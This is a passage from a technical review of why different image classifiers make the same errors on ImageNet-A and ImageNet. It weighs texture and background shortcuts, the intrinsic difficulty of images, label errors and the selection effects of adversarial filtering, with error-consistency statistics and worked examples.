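The restyled training data was Stylized-ImageNet, which contains the ImageNet photographs repainted with the textures of artworks. Average κ was 0.31 for the same architecture trained on these repainted photographs and 0.66 for a different architecture, VGG-16, trained on the originals. The transformer, which works quite differently from either, averaged 0.53. These differences are the best evidence from these experiments that training data matter.

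Some of the difference probably comes from unequal accuracy again. A network that trained on restyled photographs should be much better at recognising them than a standard ResNet-50, which could explain part of the 0.09 for those images. Unequal accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the fall in κ from 0.74 to 0.44 on sketches, because neither network had trained on them.

The silhouettes are an exception, because changing the training data hardly mattered for them (0.67 against 0.71). This makes sense if the training data differed mainly in texture, since silhouettes have no texture. But then something other than texture must make the two networks fail on the same silhouettes. The networks could share other shortcuts, because the repainted photographs still have ImageNet's poses, arrangements and combinations of objects. The silhouettes that both networks missed could also just be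 hard to recognise.

BagNet-9 suggests that architecture matters as well as data. It can only use small patches of an image, about 9 pixels across, and can't tell how they fit together. It was trained on the same photographs as ResNet-50, yet its average κ was only 0.28, slightly lower than after the change of data. Geirhos and colleagues had predicted this, because their explanation applies only to models flexible enough to find the same shortcuts. They also noted that the prediction held only weakly for the cue conflict images, and that the hypothesis might be wrong.

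The same study found early exceptions to the pattern. On sketches, most of its 52 models formed one large cluster with very similar errors. The errors of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, and SWSL, a pair of convolutional networks that learned from 940 million pictures, were much closer to people's. Some models agreed more with people than with standard networks. The number of training pictures can't be the whole reason, because a model called Noisy Student learned from 300 million and was more accurate than people, but its errors weren't similar to theirs.

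### Textures in ordinary photographs

Nearly all of the κ results above come from images that researchers had altered. *Err on the Side of Texture* looks for the same dependence on texture in unaltered photographs, including those in ImageNet-A. It describes a method for estimating which texture a photograph contains, and compares that texture with the photograph's correct label and the model's label.

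The researchers began with 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "fluffy" and "grid", which contain no objects. They ran these through an ImageNet classifier and recorded the answers. Each pair of a texture *i* and an object class *j* then got a score:

score(i, j) = P(class j | texture i) × P(texture i | class j) × (1 − H_i) × (1 − H_j)

The first term is the share of pictures of texture *i* that the model labels as *j*. The second is the share of pictures labeled *j* that show texture *i*. *H* is the entropy, which is higher when a texture's pictures are spread over many labels or a label's pictures are spread over many textures, so the last two terms lower the score for loose associations. The model associated braids with "knot" and grids with "window screen". It labeled over 25,000 of the texture pictures with more than 96% confidence.

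The method identifies the texture in a real photograph by comparing the model's 1,000 confidence values for the photograph with the 1,000 scores for each texture and picking the closest match. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher when the photograph had the most common texture for its class. More than 90% of ImageNet-A photographs had a texture that did not match their correct label, and in up to 60%, the texture matched the model's wrong answer. The results were similar for eight models, including ResNets, DenseNets and the newer ConvNeXt.

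*Err on the Side of Texture* presents this as an explanation of natural adversarial examples, but its method never measures texture separately from the model's answer. Suppose a model labels a tiny, distant dragonfly as a window screen, for whatever reason. Its confidence values will look like the ones it gives for grids, so the method assigns the photograph a "grid" texture, even if there is no grid in it. The assigned texture will then tend to match the wrong label rather than the right one, and this pattern is supposed to show that texture caused the error.

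The 90% figure is also less striking than it sounds. With 56 textures spread evenly over the classes, a wrong label chosen at random would have a different texture from the correct one about 98% of the time.

The researchers checked their method against human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best of four textures, including the one the method had chosen. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". This suggests that the method detects real textures to some extent. But the students saw ordinary ImageNet photographs, which models mostly get right. When a model correctly recognises a dog, the method will tend to choose a texture that dogs really have. The method most needed checking on ImageNet-A, where the model's answers are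 wrong.

### ImageNet-X and its sixteen factors

Asking people what is unusual about each photograph avoids this circularity. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) did this for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. An annotator saw each photograph beside three typical ones from the same class, chosen because ResNet-50 had labelled them correctly with the most confidence. The annotator then ticked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, texture, lighting, size and whether something blocked the object. Most of the analysis used only the main difference for each photograph.

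They then looked at the errors of 2,200 models. For each factor they calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 2 means the model is wrong twice as often when the factor is present. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the worst factors were an unusual texture (a shorn sheep, for example), an object in the way, and an unusual subtype such as a rare breed. All three had ratios between 2.0 and 2.1, so the model was wrong on about a third of the photographs with each factor. Ordinary convolutional networks, self-supervised networks and models with much more training data had broadly the same weak points.

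This is decent evidence that texture matters for many kinds of models, and it doesn't depend on the models' own answers the way the texture study does. But an unusual texture was the main difference in only 283 of the 50,000 photographs. Even with their higher error rate, these photographs account for only about 1% of the transformer's mistakes, and the three worst factors together account for about 4%.

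Backgrounds are an even bigger problem for the shortcut view. In 14,743 photographs, the background was the main difference from three typical pictures of the class, and models did about as well on these photographs as on the rest. If models relied heavily on backgrounds, one might expect them to do much worse. One possible answer is that a background can differ from those in the three pictures and still be normal for the class. A cow in front of a barn would count as different, but a model would have seen plenty of barns in training. ImageNet's validation photographs have much the same mix of factors as its training photographs, so few of them have backgrounds that were rare for the class in training, such as a beach behind a cow.

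Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also compared the error ratios with performance on ImageNet-A. Models that did relatively badly on photographs with unusual textures also did relatively badly on ImageNet-A, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for unusual shapes (0.96) and small objects (0.94) were about as high, so they can't show which of the three factors matters. All three may simply reflect how good the models are overall.

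Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that labeling errors may explain some of the models' shared weak points, since ImageNet's original labels are also less accurate on the factors that the best models handle poorly. A model that correctly names a rare breed is counted as wrong if the label is wrong. Models that share a weak point may also fail on different images. Two models could each misclassify a third of the photographs with unusual textures without misclassifying the same ones.

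### Patterns taken straight from the training data

The studies so far work backwards from models' errors to a cue, but Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski start from the training data in *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026). They searched ImageNet for visual patterns with a strong statistical link to particular labels and used statistical controls to remove links that could have arisen by chance. They then tested whether the remaining patterns changed models' predictions.

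The patterns pushed models towards particular labels predictably, and more precisely than general damage to the picture would. The effect carried over to models with different architectures. Mandal and colleagues conclude that some weaknesses come from the structure of the dataset rather than the quirks of one model.

Attackers can make patterns that fool several architectures, usually by studying how some model responds. Such a pattern might exploit something the models share for reasons unrelated to the data. Mandal and colleagues instead built their patterns from the dataset's statistics, without tuning them to any model, so the effect is much harder to explain unless the models learned those statistics from the data.

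The effect seems fairly mild, though. According to a summary that accompanies one online copy of Mandal and colleagues' paper, the patterns move the target label up the model's ranking, often into its top few answers, but don't consistently make it the first answer. Accuracy on ImageNet-A depends only on the first answer. The experiments also apply a computed pattern to a picture, so they show that models share cues from the data, but not that these cues cause the errors on unaltered photographs.

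An earlier study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), provides weaker evidence for the same view. It used 100 images and three networks to construct patterns that trigger a wrong answer, although nobody had tampered with the networks. The patterns also worked on other architectures trained on the same dataset, though one type was somewhat less effective on three of them. The researchers suspect that the networks had all learned the same superficial features. But transfer between models trained on the same data can't show that the data are responsible unless transfer is weaker between models trained on different data.

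### Why removing the cues did not help much

In Basart's experiments, neither training on repainted photographs nor pretraining on scenes improved ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A much. This is some evidence against the view that misleading cues cause most of the failures on that dataset.

Results from adversarial training also count against the texture explanation. In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a ResNet-50 was trained against altered pictures, the more it relied on shape. The most strongly trained one relied on shape more than nearly all the other models they tested. In Basart's experiments, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training did slightly worse on ImageNet-A than one with ordinary training. The two sets of experiments used different networks, but together they suggest that a model can rely much less on texture and still fail on almost all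 of the photographs in ImageNet-A.

Supporters of the shortcut view reasonably reply that removing one shortcut leaves the others. A repainted photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder still shows the feeder, so the network can still learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds. The network in the scene experiment also trained on ImageNet afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that weaknesses shift in this way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained many copies of ResNet-50, varying only how they altered the training pictures. Blurring the pictures made the network better at handling unusual textures but worse at handling unusual poses. Random cropping helped with poses and partly visible objects but hurt performance on small objects and unusual backgrounds. Changing the colours helped with dark pictures and odd colours but also hurt performance on poses. A network that stops using one cue may rely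 more on another, so its total score may hardly change.

If a treatment fails, one can always reply that some other shortcut was responsible, so this reply can excuse almost any result. It is attractive because the errors in ImageNet-A are so varied, and there may well be hundreds of minor cues, each affecting a few photographs. But in that case "shortcuts" is more a name for many separate causes than a single common cause, and it does little to help predict which photograph will fool the next model.

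Researchers could test this view more strictly by specifying the cue in advance. They could take photographs of shovels that several models misclassify and put snow behind the shovels without changing the shovels. If the models then all classify the photographs as shovels, the missing snow was a shared cause of their errors. A different, equally plain background would serve as a control, because the models might improve only because the picture is easier. None of the studies described here did this with ImageNet-A. Mandal and colleagues came closest, since they chose their patterns from the data before they saw how the models would respond.

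## The view that some images are hard for every model

Separately trained models could also fail on the same images because some images are harder than others, even if the models haven't learned any of the same cues. For example, most models may get a blurred or cluttered photograph wrong, but for different reasons.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In the early 1980s, engineers who needed very reliable software, such as for flight control, considered having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This works best if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), that the programs probably won't fail independently, even if each team works alone.

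Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programmers who might write the program. For each input, θ is the proportion of them whose program would get it wrong. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls θ the difficulty of the input and describes the idea as the first major breakthrough in modelling such systems.

The same reasoning applies to image classifiers. Draw two models at random from a population and show them the same image. Each has probability θ of getting it wrong, and the draws are independent, so both get it wrong with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the images (written E) gives

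P(one model wrong) = E[θ]

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which two models would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between images. It is zero if every image is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if some images are harder than others, randomly drawn models fail together more often than independence predicts.

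Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

The effect is much larger when difficulty is very uneven. Suppose 90% of images have θ = 0.02 and the other 10% have θ = 0.82:

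| Images | Share of all images | θ | One model wrong | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.02 | 1.8% | 0.036% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.82 | 8.2% | 6.724% |
| All | 100% | | 10% | 6.76% |

If the two models' errors were independent, both would fail on 1% of images. In this example, both fail on 6.76%, and when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 67.6% of the time.

For models drawn in this way, error consistency has a simple formula, where p is the average error rate:

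κ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

Here κ is 0.0576 / 0.09 = 0.64. If every image were either certain to fool a model or certain not to, κ would be 1.

Models can fail together more often than they would by chance even if no image is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs would still fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, because all their failures occur within the same 1% of inputs.

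The formula gives an average over random pairs. Two particular programs can still happen to fail on entirely different inputs.

### Trivial and impossible photographs

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, measured how unevenly difficulty is distributed across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They trained many variants of ResNet-18, a small member of the ResNet family, mostly changing one thing at a time, such as the random starting values, the order of the photographs, the learning rate or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers). One variant replaced the architecture with DenseNet-121. They also trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared them with each other.

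κ was around 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture made about as much difference as changing nothing and letting the graphics card's calculations vary slightly from run to run. These values are more trustworthy than most because they come from 50,000 photographs and the networks had similar accuracies, between 65.87% and 71.47%.

Meding and colleagues then counted how many of 13 networks got each photograph right. The last column below shows roughly what would happen if every photograph were equally hard and the networks erred independently:

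| Result across the 13 networks | Observed | Equal difficulty, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 48.2% | 0.8% |
| Some right, some wrong | 37.5% | 99.2% |
| All wrong | 14.3% | Almost none |

"Trivial or Impossible" calls the photographs that every network gets right "trivial" and the ones that every network gets wrong "impossible". Assuming that most photographs are easy and that harder ones become steadily rarer did not reproduce the observed pattern. The pattern requires a distribution of difficulty with a peak at each end.

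The thirteen networks were closely related, so Meding and colleagues repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be very different. These included a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, an adversarially trained network, one trained on repainted photographs, the self-supervised SimCLR, CLIP and SWSL. This time 46.0% of the photographs were trivial, meaning that at least ten models classified them correctly, and 11.5% were impossible, meaning that at least ten got them wrong. Every impossible photograph therefore fooled CLIP, SWSL or both, although each had been trained on hundreds of millions of images outside ImageNet.

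*Ten Architectures, One Error* reports a similar split in hyperspectral images. It counts how many of ten models missed each pixel. The number of pixels falls as that count rises to six, then increases again at nine and ten. All ten architectures missed 1,779 pixels in one run, and all ten missed 1,156 of those same pixels in each of the other four runs, so most of these errors did not depend on the particular training run.

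Difficulty can produce this pattern without any misleading background or texture. Meding and colleagues made a dataset of pure noise with 100 classes, which differed only in how strongly the pixels varied around a medium grey. The standard deviation rose in steps of 1, from 1 in the first class to 100 in the last. Classes 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart because one varies twice as much as the other, but classes 99 and 100 differ by only 1%. Networks trained on this noise agreed about as strongly as networks trained on photographs, and their errors had the same two-peaked pattern. This shows that overlap between classes is enough to make models fail together, although it doesn't show how often that happens with photographs.

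### Removing the extremes

If models agree only because some images are easier than others, they should stop agreeing on images of similar difficulty. Meding and colleagues tested this by removing the trivial and impossible photographs and recalculating κ on the rest. κ dropped sharply, often to nearly zero. They concluded that differences in difficulty had hidden real differences between the models.

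An obvious objection is that removing the images on which all the models agree is bound to reduce agreement. Meding and colleagues reply that κ compares two models at a time, and any two can still agree on a photograph where a third differs. They are right that κ doesn't have to fall to zero. If the eleven models belonged to two families, and the members of each family always succeeded and failed together, removing the photographs on which both families agreed would leave κ at 1 within each family.

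But the removal itself lowers κ somewhat. If eleven models classified the images in the two-difficulty example above, removing every image that all eleven get right or all get wrong would lower κ for any two of them from 0.64 to about 0.45, even though the models are the same. The removal also magnifies differences in accuracy, which limit how high κ can go. The gap between the best and worst ResNet-18 variants grows from 5.6 points to about 15 on the photographs that remain. These two effects probably explain part of the drop, but a κ near zero still suggests that, outside the easiest and hardest photographs, many pairs of models agree little more than they would by chance.

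However, the experiment can't separate difficulty from shared shortcuts. If every model has learned to expect cows on grass and misses a cow on a beach, the beach photograph counts as impossible and Meding and colleagues remove it. κ then falls, just as it would if they removed a photograph that every model missed because it was blurred.

This is a problem with θ in general, because θ is the share of a population of models that fail on an image and doesn't explain why they fail. So the difficulty view competes with the shortcut view only if it includes the claim that the difficulty comes from the image itself and would remain for models with different training.

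### What people notice about the hard photographs

Meding and colleagues also asked whether people can tell which photographs are hard for networks. Nine people, two of whom knew nothing about this kind of research, each saw 149 pairs of one trivial and one impossible photograph, and chose the one they thought a network would find harder. They were right 81% of the time on average, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. Their choices were also fairly consistent with each other (average κ of 0.59).

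The impossible photographs must therefore have visible features that set them apart. To find out which, the researchers showed eight people 300 photographs and asked three questions about each one. They left out photographs with known label errors and compared the answers with the networks' average accuracy:

| People's answer | Average accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|
| One category is clearly the main one | 64% |
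| Perhaps there is a main category | 44% |
| There is no main category | 37% |
| The object's presentation is normal | 61% |
| It is slightly odd | 55% |
| It is very odd | 34% |

Accuracy also tended to be lower for photographs with more kinds of object. The correlation was −0.37, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Meding and colleagues say that none of these factors fully explains what makes a photograph impossible.

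An odd viewpoint could make an object hard to recognise. But a photograph with several objects may count as hard only because ImageNet accepts one answer. If it shows a desk with a laptop, a mug and a lamp, and the label is "mug", a model that answers "laptop" is marked wrong even though it recognised an object correctly.

### Faulty and ambiguous labels

Wrong labels make models fail on the same images even when the models recognise those images correctly. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, two models that recognise everything perfectly will both be marked wrong on exactly those images, so κ is 1. If each model also makes independent mistakes on 5% of the correctly labelled images, κ is still about 0.53.

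Meding and colleagues concluded that wrong labels make the split between trivial and impossible photographs more extreme but don't cause it. They relied on an earlier survey that found errors in around 6% of ImageNet's validation labels. That survey searched automatically for suspicious labels and had people check them, so it could have missed many photographs with several valid answers.

More recent work suggests that labelling matters much more. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* sorted each model's errors by checking them against a list of possible explanations, starting with the least serious. It first checked whether the model's answer was an equivalent or broader class, then whether it named something else in the photograph. If neither applied, it checked whether the model had confused two very similar classes. It also checked for objects outside ImageNet's list,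 highly unusual examples, and classes that often appear together. It counted any remaining error as a severe failure.

Answers that named another object in the photograph accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. For the best models, all the explanations together covered up to 95%. This figure is somewhat generous because the order of the checks means that an error that fits two explanations is always counted under the milder one. Experts had already sorted one model's errors by hand. The automatic method failed to explain 16% of the errors they had explained, and it agreed with them on 73% of the rest.

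Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had people relabel the validation photographs in 625 of the 1,000 classes. They mostly left out animals that only an expert could tell apart. The annotators listed every ImageNet object they could find in each of the 31,250 photographs:

| What the annotators found | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| One object, matching the original label | 51.8% |
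| One object, different from the original label | 6.1% |
| Several objects, including the original label | 34.4% |
| Several objects, not including the original label | 3.5% |
| No object from ImageNet's list | 4.3% |

So the annotators rejected the original label on nearly 14% of the photographs, and just over half had one object and an undisputed label. Kisel and colleagues' results make it possible to compare models' error rates on this undisputed half with their error rates on the rest, using the original labels for both:

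| Model | Type of model | Errors on undisputed photographs | Errors on all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Image classifier trained on ImageNet | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Image classifier trained on ImageNet | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Trained on pictures with text | 7.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | Language model that accepts images | 13.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Language model that accepts images | 22.2% | 41.0% |

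All five models did much worse on the second group, although they differ greatly in design and training. This kind of variation in θ makes models fail together. Much of it comes from the labels, but not all, because photographs with several objects also tend to be more cluttered.

About 57% of EVA-02's errors under the original labels counted as correct answers under the new ones. Some of these answers were for photographs with no valid label, for which Kisel and colleagues accept any answer.

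EVA-02's overall accuracy hardly changed, however, going from 90.13% to 90.04%. It lost about 1,800 correct answers because they matched original labels that the annotators rejected. These were about 60% of the photographs where the annotators found an ImageNet object but rejected the original label. GPT-4o gave the rejected label on about 38% of those photographs, and its accuracy rose from 76.40% to 82.36%. The difference probably arose because EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects. Faulty labels can therefore hide shared failures as well as create them, since models that learned the same labelling errors are all marked correct.

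The new labels have problems too. The annotators could see 20 suggestions from existing models, which may have made them more willing to accept a model's answer. Kisel and colleagues later had annotators recheck photographs whose new labels excluded the original label and disagreed with GPT-4o. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

Labels explain far less on ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked clear photographs of single objects by hand. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* could explain at most half of the best models' errors there. For living things, the main explanation was confusion between similar classes, which covered up to 47% of errors. At most about 6% of errors fitted the paper's test for misleading context, even among man-made objects. But that test would miss many shortcuts, because it only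 covers pairs of ImageNet classes that often appear together, and neither grass nor snow is a class.

### When experts fail too

Photographs that people also get wrong are the clearest cases of intrinsic difficulty. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* tested for such cases using magnified photographs of skin. The researchers showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the images that all their networks had misdiagnosed and 80 that all of them had diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists weren't told the correct diagnoses.

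The dermatologists agreed with the official diagnosis on 66.2% of the images that were easy for the networks and only 29.6% of the hard ones. They also agreed less with one another on the hard images. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because for 245 of the 254 hard images whose label source the researchers could trace, a laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis by examining tissue. Poor image quality was part of the problem. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the hard group.

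The comparison slightly exaggerates the link between human and machine difficulty, because it leaves out images that only some networks got wrong. But the experts' accuracy dropped by a large amount, and they hadn't learned from the networks' training set. For these images, a lack of visible information explains the shared failures better than a shortcut does.

### Hard for models but easy for people

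People can identify the object in most ImageNet-A photographs, so whatever made the photographs hard for models did not make them equally hard for people.

People may recognise one photograph instantly and another only after a longer look, and accuracy alone can miss this difference. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* measures it by flashing images on a screen and finding the shortest time people need to see each one to identify the object. If people need unusually long flashes for the ImageNet-A photographs, then those photographs are harder for people as well as for models, even though people can still identify the objects.

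Meding and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible. People could usually tell which photographs a network would misclassify, so they noticed something awkward about them. But a person can notice that a photograph is cluttered and still identify what it shows.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) compared difficulty for models and people more directly. Before a model chooses a label, it turns the image into a long list of numbers. Two models can store the same information in lists that look different, so the researchers rotated the lists from many models to match as closely as possible. They then measured how similar the models' lists were for each new image.

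Images that produced similar lists in one group of models usually did so in other groups. This was true for convolutional networks and transformers, for large and small models, and for models trained with and without labels. The lists were also more similar when more models gave an image the same label. These results support the idea that some images are harder than others for many kinds of models.

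But two other results are evidence against the idea that the difficulty lies in the image alone. The scores from trained models were largely unrelated to those from untrained networks, so the pattern depends on learning. The trained models' scores also showed no significant relationship with how easily people could recognise the object, how consistently they named it or how well they remembered the image. This second result is less clear, because Saha and colleagues also report that the images with the least similar lists tend to look cluttered or ambiguous to people.

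ImageNet-A's history provides a simpler test. A model's error rate on the collection is a rough estimate of the photographs' average θ for models of its kind. That rate fell from about 0.97 for VGG-16 to 0.72 for DeiT-base. Li and colleagues report that by early 2021 an EfficientNet-B7 (a larger convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet with an improved form of adversarial training had reached 44.70% accuracy, or a θ of about 0.55. The photographs did not change, so the earlier models failed on many of them because of how those models worked or what they had learned.

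## The view that the selection of images exaggerates the effect

ResNet-50 misclassified every photograph in ImageNet-A. Low scores on the collection may therefore reflect the weaknesses of ResNet-50 and other models of its time more than those of vision models in general. On this view, the shared failures are real, but choosing images by one model's errors makes those failures look more severe or more common than they are.

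### A bend at ResNet-50

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet-A and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. When they plotted the two scores against each other, the points formed a line with a bend, which they call a knee. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

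Scores start to rise steeply at the accuracy of the model that chose the photographs, and there would be no obvious reason for this if the photographs were simply hard for vision models. Selection would also explain how steep the rise is. Suppose the filter model gets 90% of ordinary photographs right, and a test set consists entirely of its errors. A newer model that corrects a tenth of those errors and makes no new ones will score 91% on ordinary photographs and 10% on the filtered set, where the filter model scored 0%. Each point gained on ordinary photographs then comes with a gain of ten points on the filtered set, which is close to what Taori and colleagues found.

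The flat part of the line is harder to attribute to selection. Weaker models score near chance because the filter removed nearly all the photographs they could classify, so the photographs they get right are mostly ones that ResNet-50 also gets right. Models that failed independently would not show this pattern.

Taori and colleagues found no such bend on test sets that nobody had filtered with a model. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, whose makers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. On both, the first models lost less accuracy than on ImageNet-A, but later models were slow to close the gap. To measure progress, the researchers fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on ImageNet, and defined

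effective robustness = actual accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted by the line

The line predicted that Noisy Student, the model trained on 300 million extra images, would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was only 1.1 points.

Those results are from 2020. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five newer models that classify pictures by matching them to text. The models scored between 69.3% and 87.3% on ImageNet-A, but all five still scored about 6 or 7 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. One of them, Seed-ViT, scored 85.5% on ImageNet-A and 83.6% on ImageNet. This comparison makes its ImageNet-A result look a little better than it is, because a model usually chooses from 200 classes on ImageNet-A and from 1,000 on ImageNet.

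Models can make quick progress on unfiltered sets too, so ObjectNet fits the contrast less well than it used to. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intermediate version of its model scored 83.3% on ImageNet, 77.8% on ImageNetV2 and 85.8% on ObjectNet, though ObjectNet also has fewer classes. The lasting gap on ImageNetV2 may also come partly from how people selected its images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the real drop is less than 3.6 points.

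Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the test photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found test sets of this kind in the training data of CLIP, the model that learned from captioned pictures. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a training set of billions of web pictures could easily include some of them.

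### Filtered tests in other fields

Language researchers had already seen a new model do well on a filtered test soon after its release. Swag, published in 2018, tests common sense about everyday situations, and its makers used models to filter out easy questions. The best model at release scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce tests "that are only hard for a specific (existing) class of models".

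*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more recent example, an academic test to which contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed on it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and expert review reduced them to 2,500. The best model that could take the full test scored 8.0%, and the paper describes the low score as partly by design. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025, because models had quickly gone from almost no correct answers to almost all correct on other tests.

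Fast progress on a filtered test is only moderate evidence that selection exaggerated the problem, because the models may have become much better. Some filtered tests also stay hard for stronger models. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the examples they usually get right, and repeats the process on what is left.

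"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" applies AFLite to a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One filtered version used a fairly weak language model to represent the sentences. The much stronger RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original test and 78.9% on this version, while human accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 82.3%. RoBERTa also had less training data for the filtered version, but that probably explains only about 4 of the 14 points it lost.

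### What selection can and cannot do

If models failed independently, selecting images that fool one model would not make others fail on them. A new model would keep its usual accuracy of about 90% on the filtered images, but DenseNet-121 scored only 2.16%. Filtering also doesn't always produce errors that transfer reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a language test on which BERT's errors often failed to carry over to GPT-1, a weaker model, and they cite this as a reason why transfer couldn't be taken for granted with photographs.

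But selection can greatly magnify a modest tendency to fail together. If models A and B are drawn at random from a population, the chance that B is wrong on an image that A gets wrong is

P(B wrong | A wrong) = E[θ²] / E[θ]

In the earlier example with two levels of difficulty, 10% of images had θ = 0.82 and the rest had θ = 0.02. Hard images make up only a tenth of the pool but most of any one model's errors, so a filter concentrates them:

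| Images kept | Share that are hard | Error rate of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
| Those that one filter model gets wrong | 82% | 67.6% |
| Those that two filter models both get wrong | 99.5% | 81.6% |
| Those that three filter models all get wrong | 99.99% | 82.0% |

Keeping only the images that one model misclassifies raises the new model's error rate from 10% to 67.6%, although neither the new model nor any of the images has changed. Someone who saw only the results on the filtered set would think the new model was very poor.

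The new model's error rate in the last column also has a ceiling of 82%, however many filter models are used, because no image in the pool is harder than that. Filtering can only select hard images that are already in the pool. So when VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 both get about 98% of ImageNet-A wrong, the websites must have contained thousands of photographs with a θ close to 1 for models of that period.

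### Relatives of the filter model

These calculations treat all models as random draws from one population. But some models resemble the filter model much more than others do, and the selection of images may lower their accuracy more.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 18 language models. They used each model to filter four language tests with AFLite, and ran all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all the models. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

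Filtering still put the filter's own model at the greatest disadvantage. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed a lot from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues advise against judging how hard a filtered test is by the score of the model used to filter it.

They also found that stronger filters kept more examples whose labels the human annotators had disagreed about. A filter can't separate difficult examples from badly labelled ones, because the model is marked wrong on both. Bad labels are less of a worry for ImageNet-A, because the graduate students checked every photograph.

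Wang and colleagues provide a comparison with photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, sorted them by background, and looked for classes in which one CLIP model did much better on some backgrounds than on others. For each of the 45 classes they kept, the model's best background became the "easy" group and its worst became the "hard" group. Polar bears on snow were easy, for example, and polar bears on grass were hard. They then tested other models on the same groups:

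| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, which chose the groups | 400 million captioned pictures | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion captioned pictures | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14, a larger model | The same 400 million pictures | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
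| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The model that chose the groups had the largest drop, nearly twice that of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Part of its drop is due to chance. If a model happens to do badly on a few pictures with one background, that background is more likely to end up in its hard group, and another model won't share those chance errors. But every model in the table did worse on the hard group, including those trained on ImageNet, so selection by one CLIP model didn't create the whole effect.

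These results also undermine simple rankings of models by robustness. CLIP models are known for robustness because they do well on sets such as ImageNet-A, whose images were filtered using a model trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that when images were selected using a CLIP model, models trained on ImageNet generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models.

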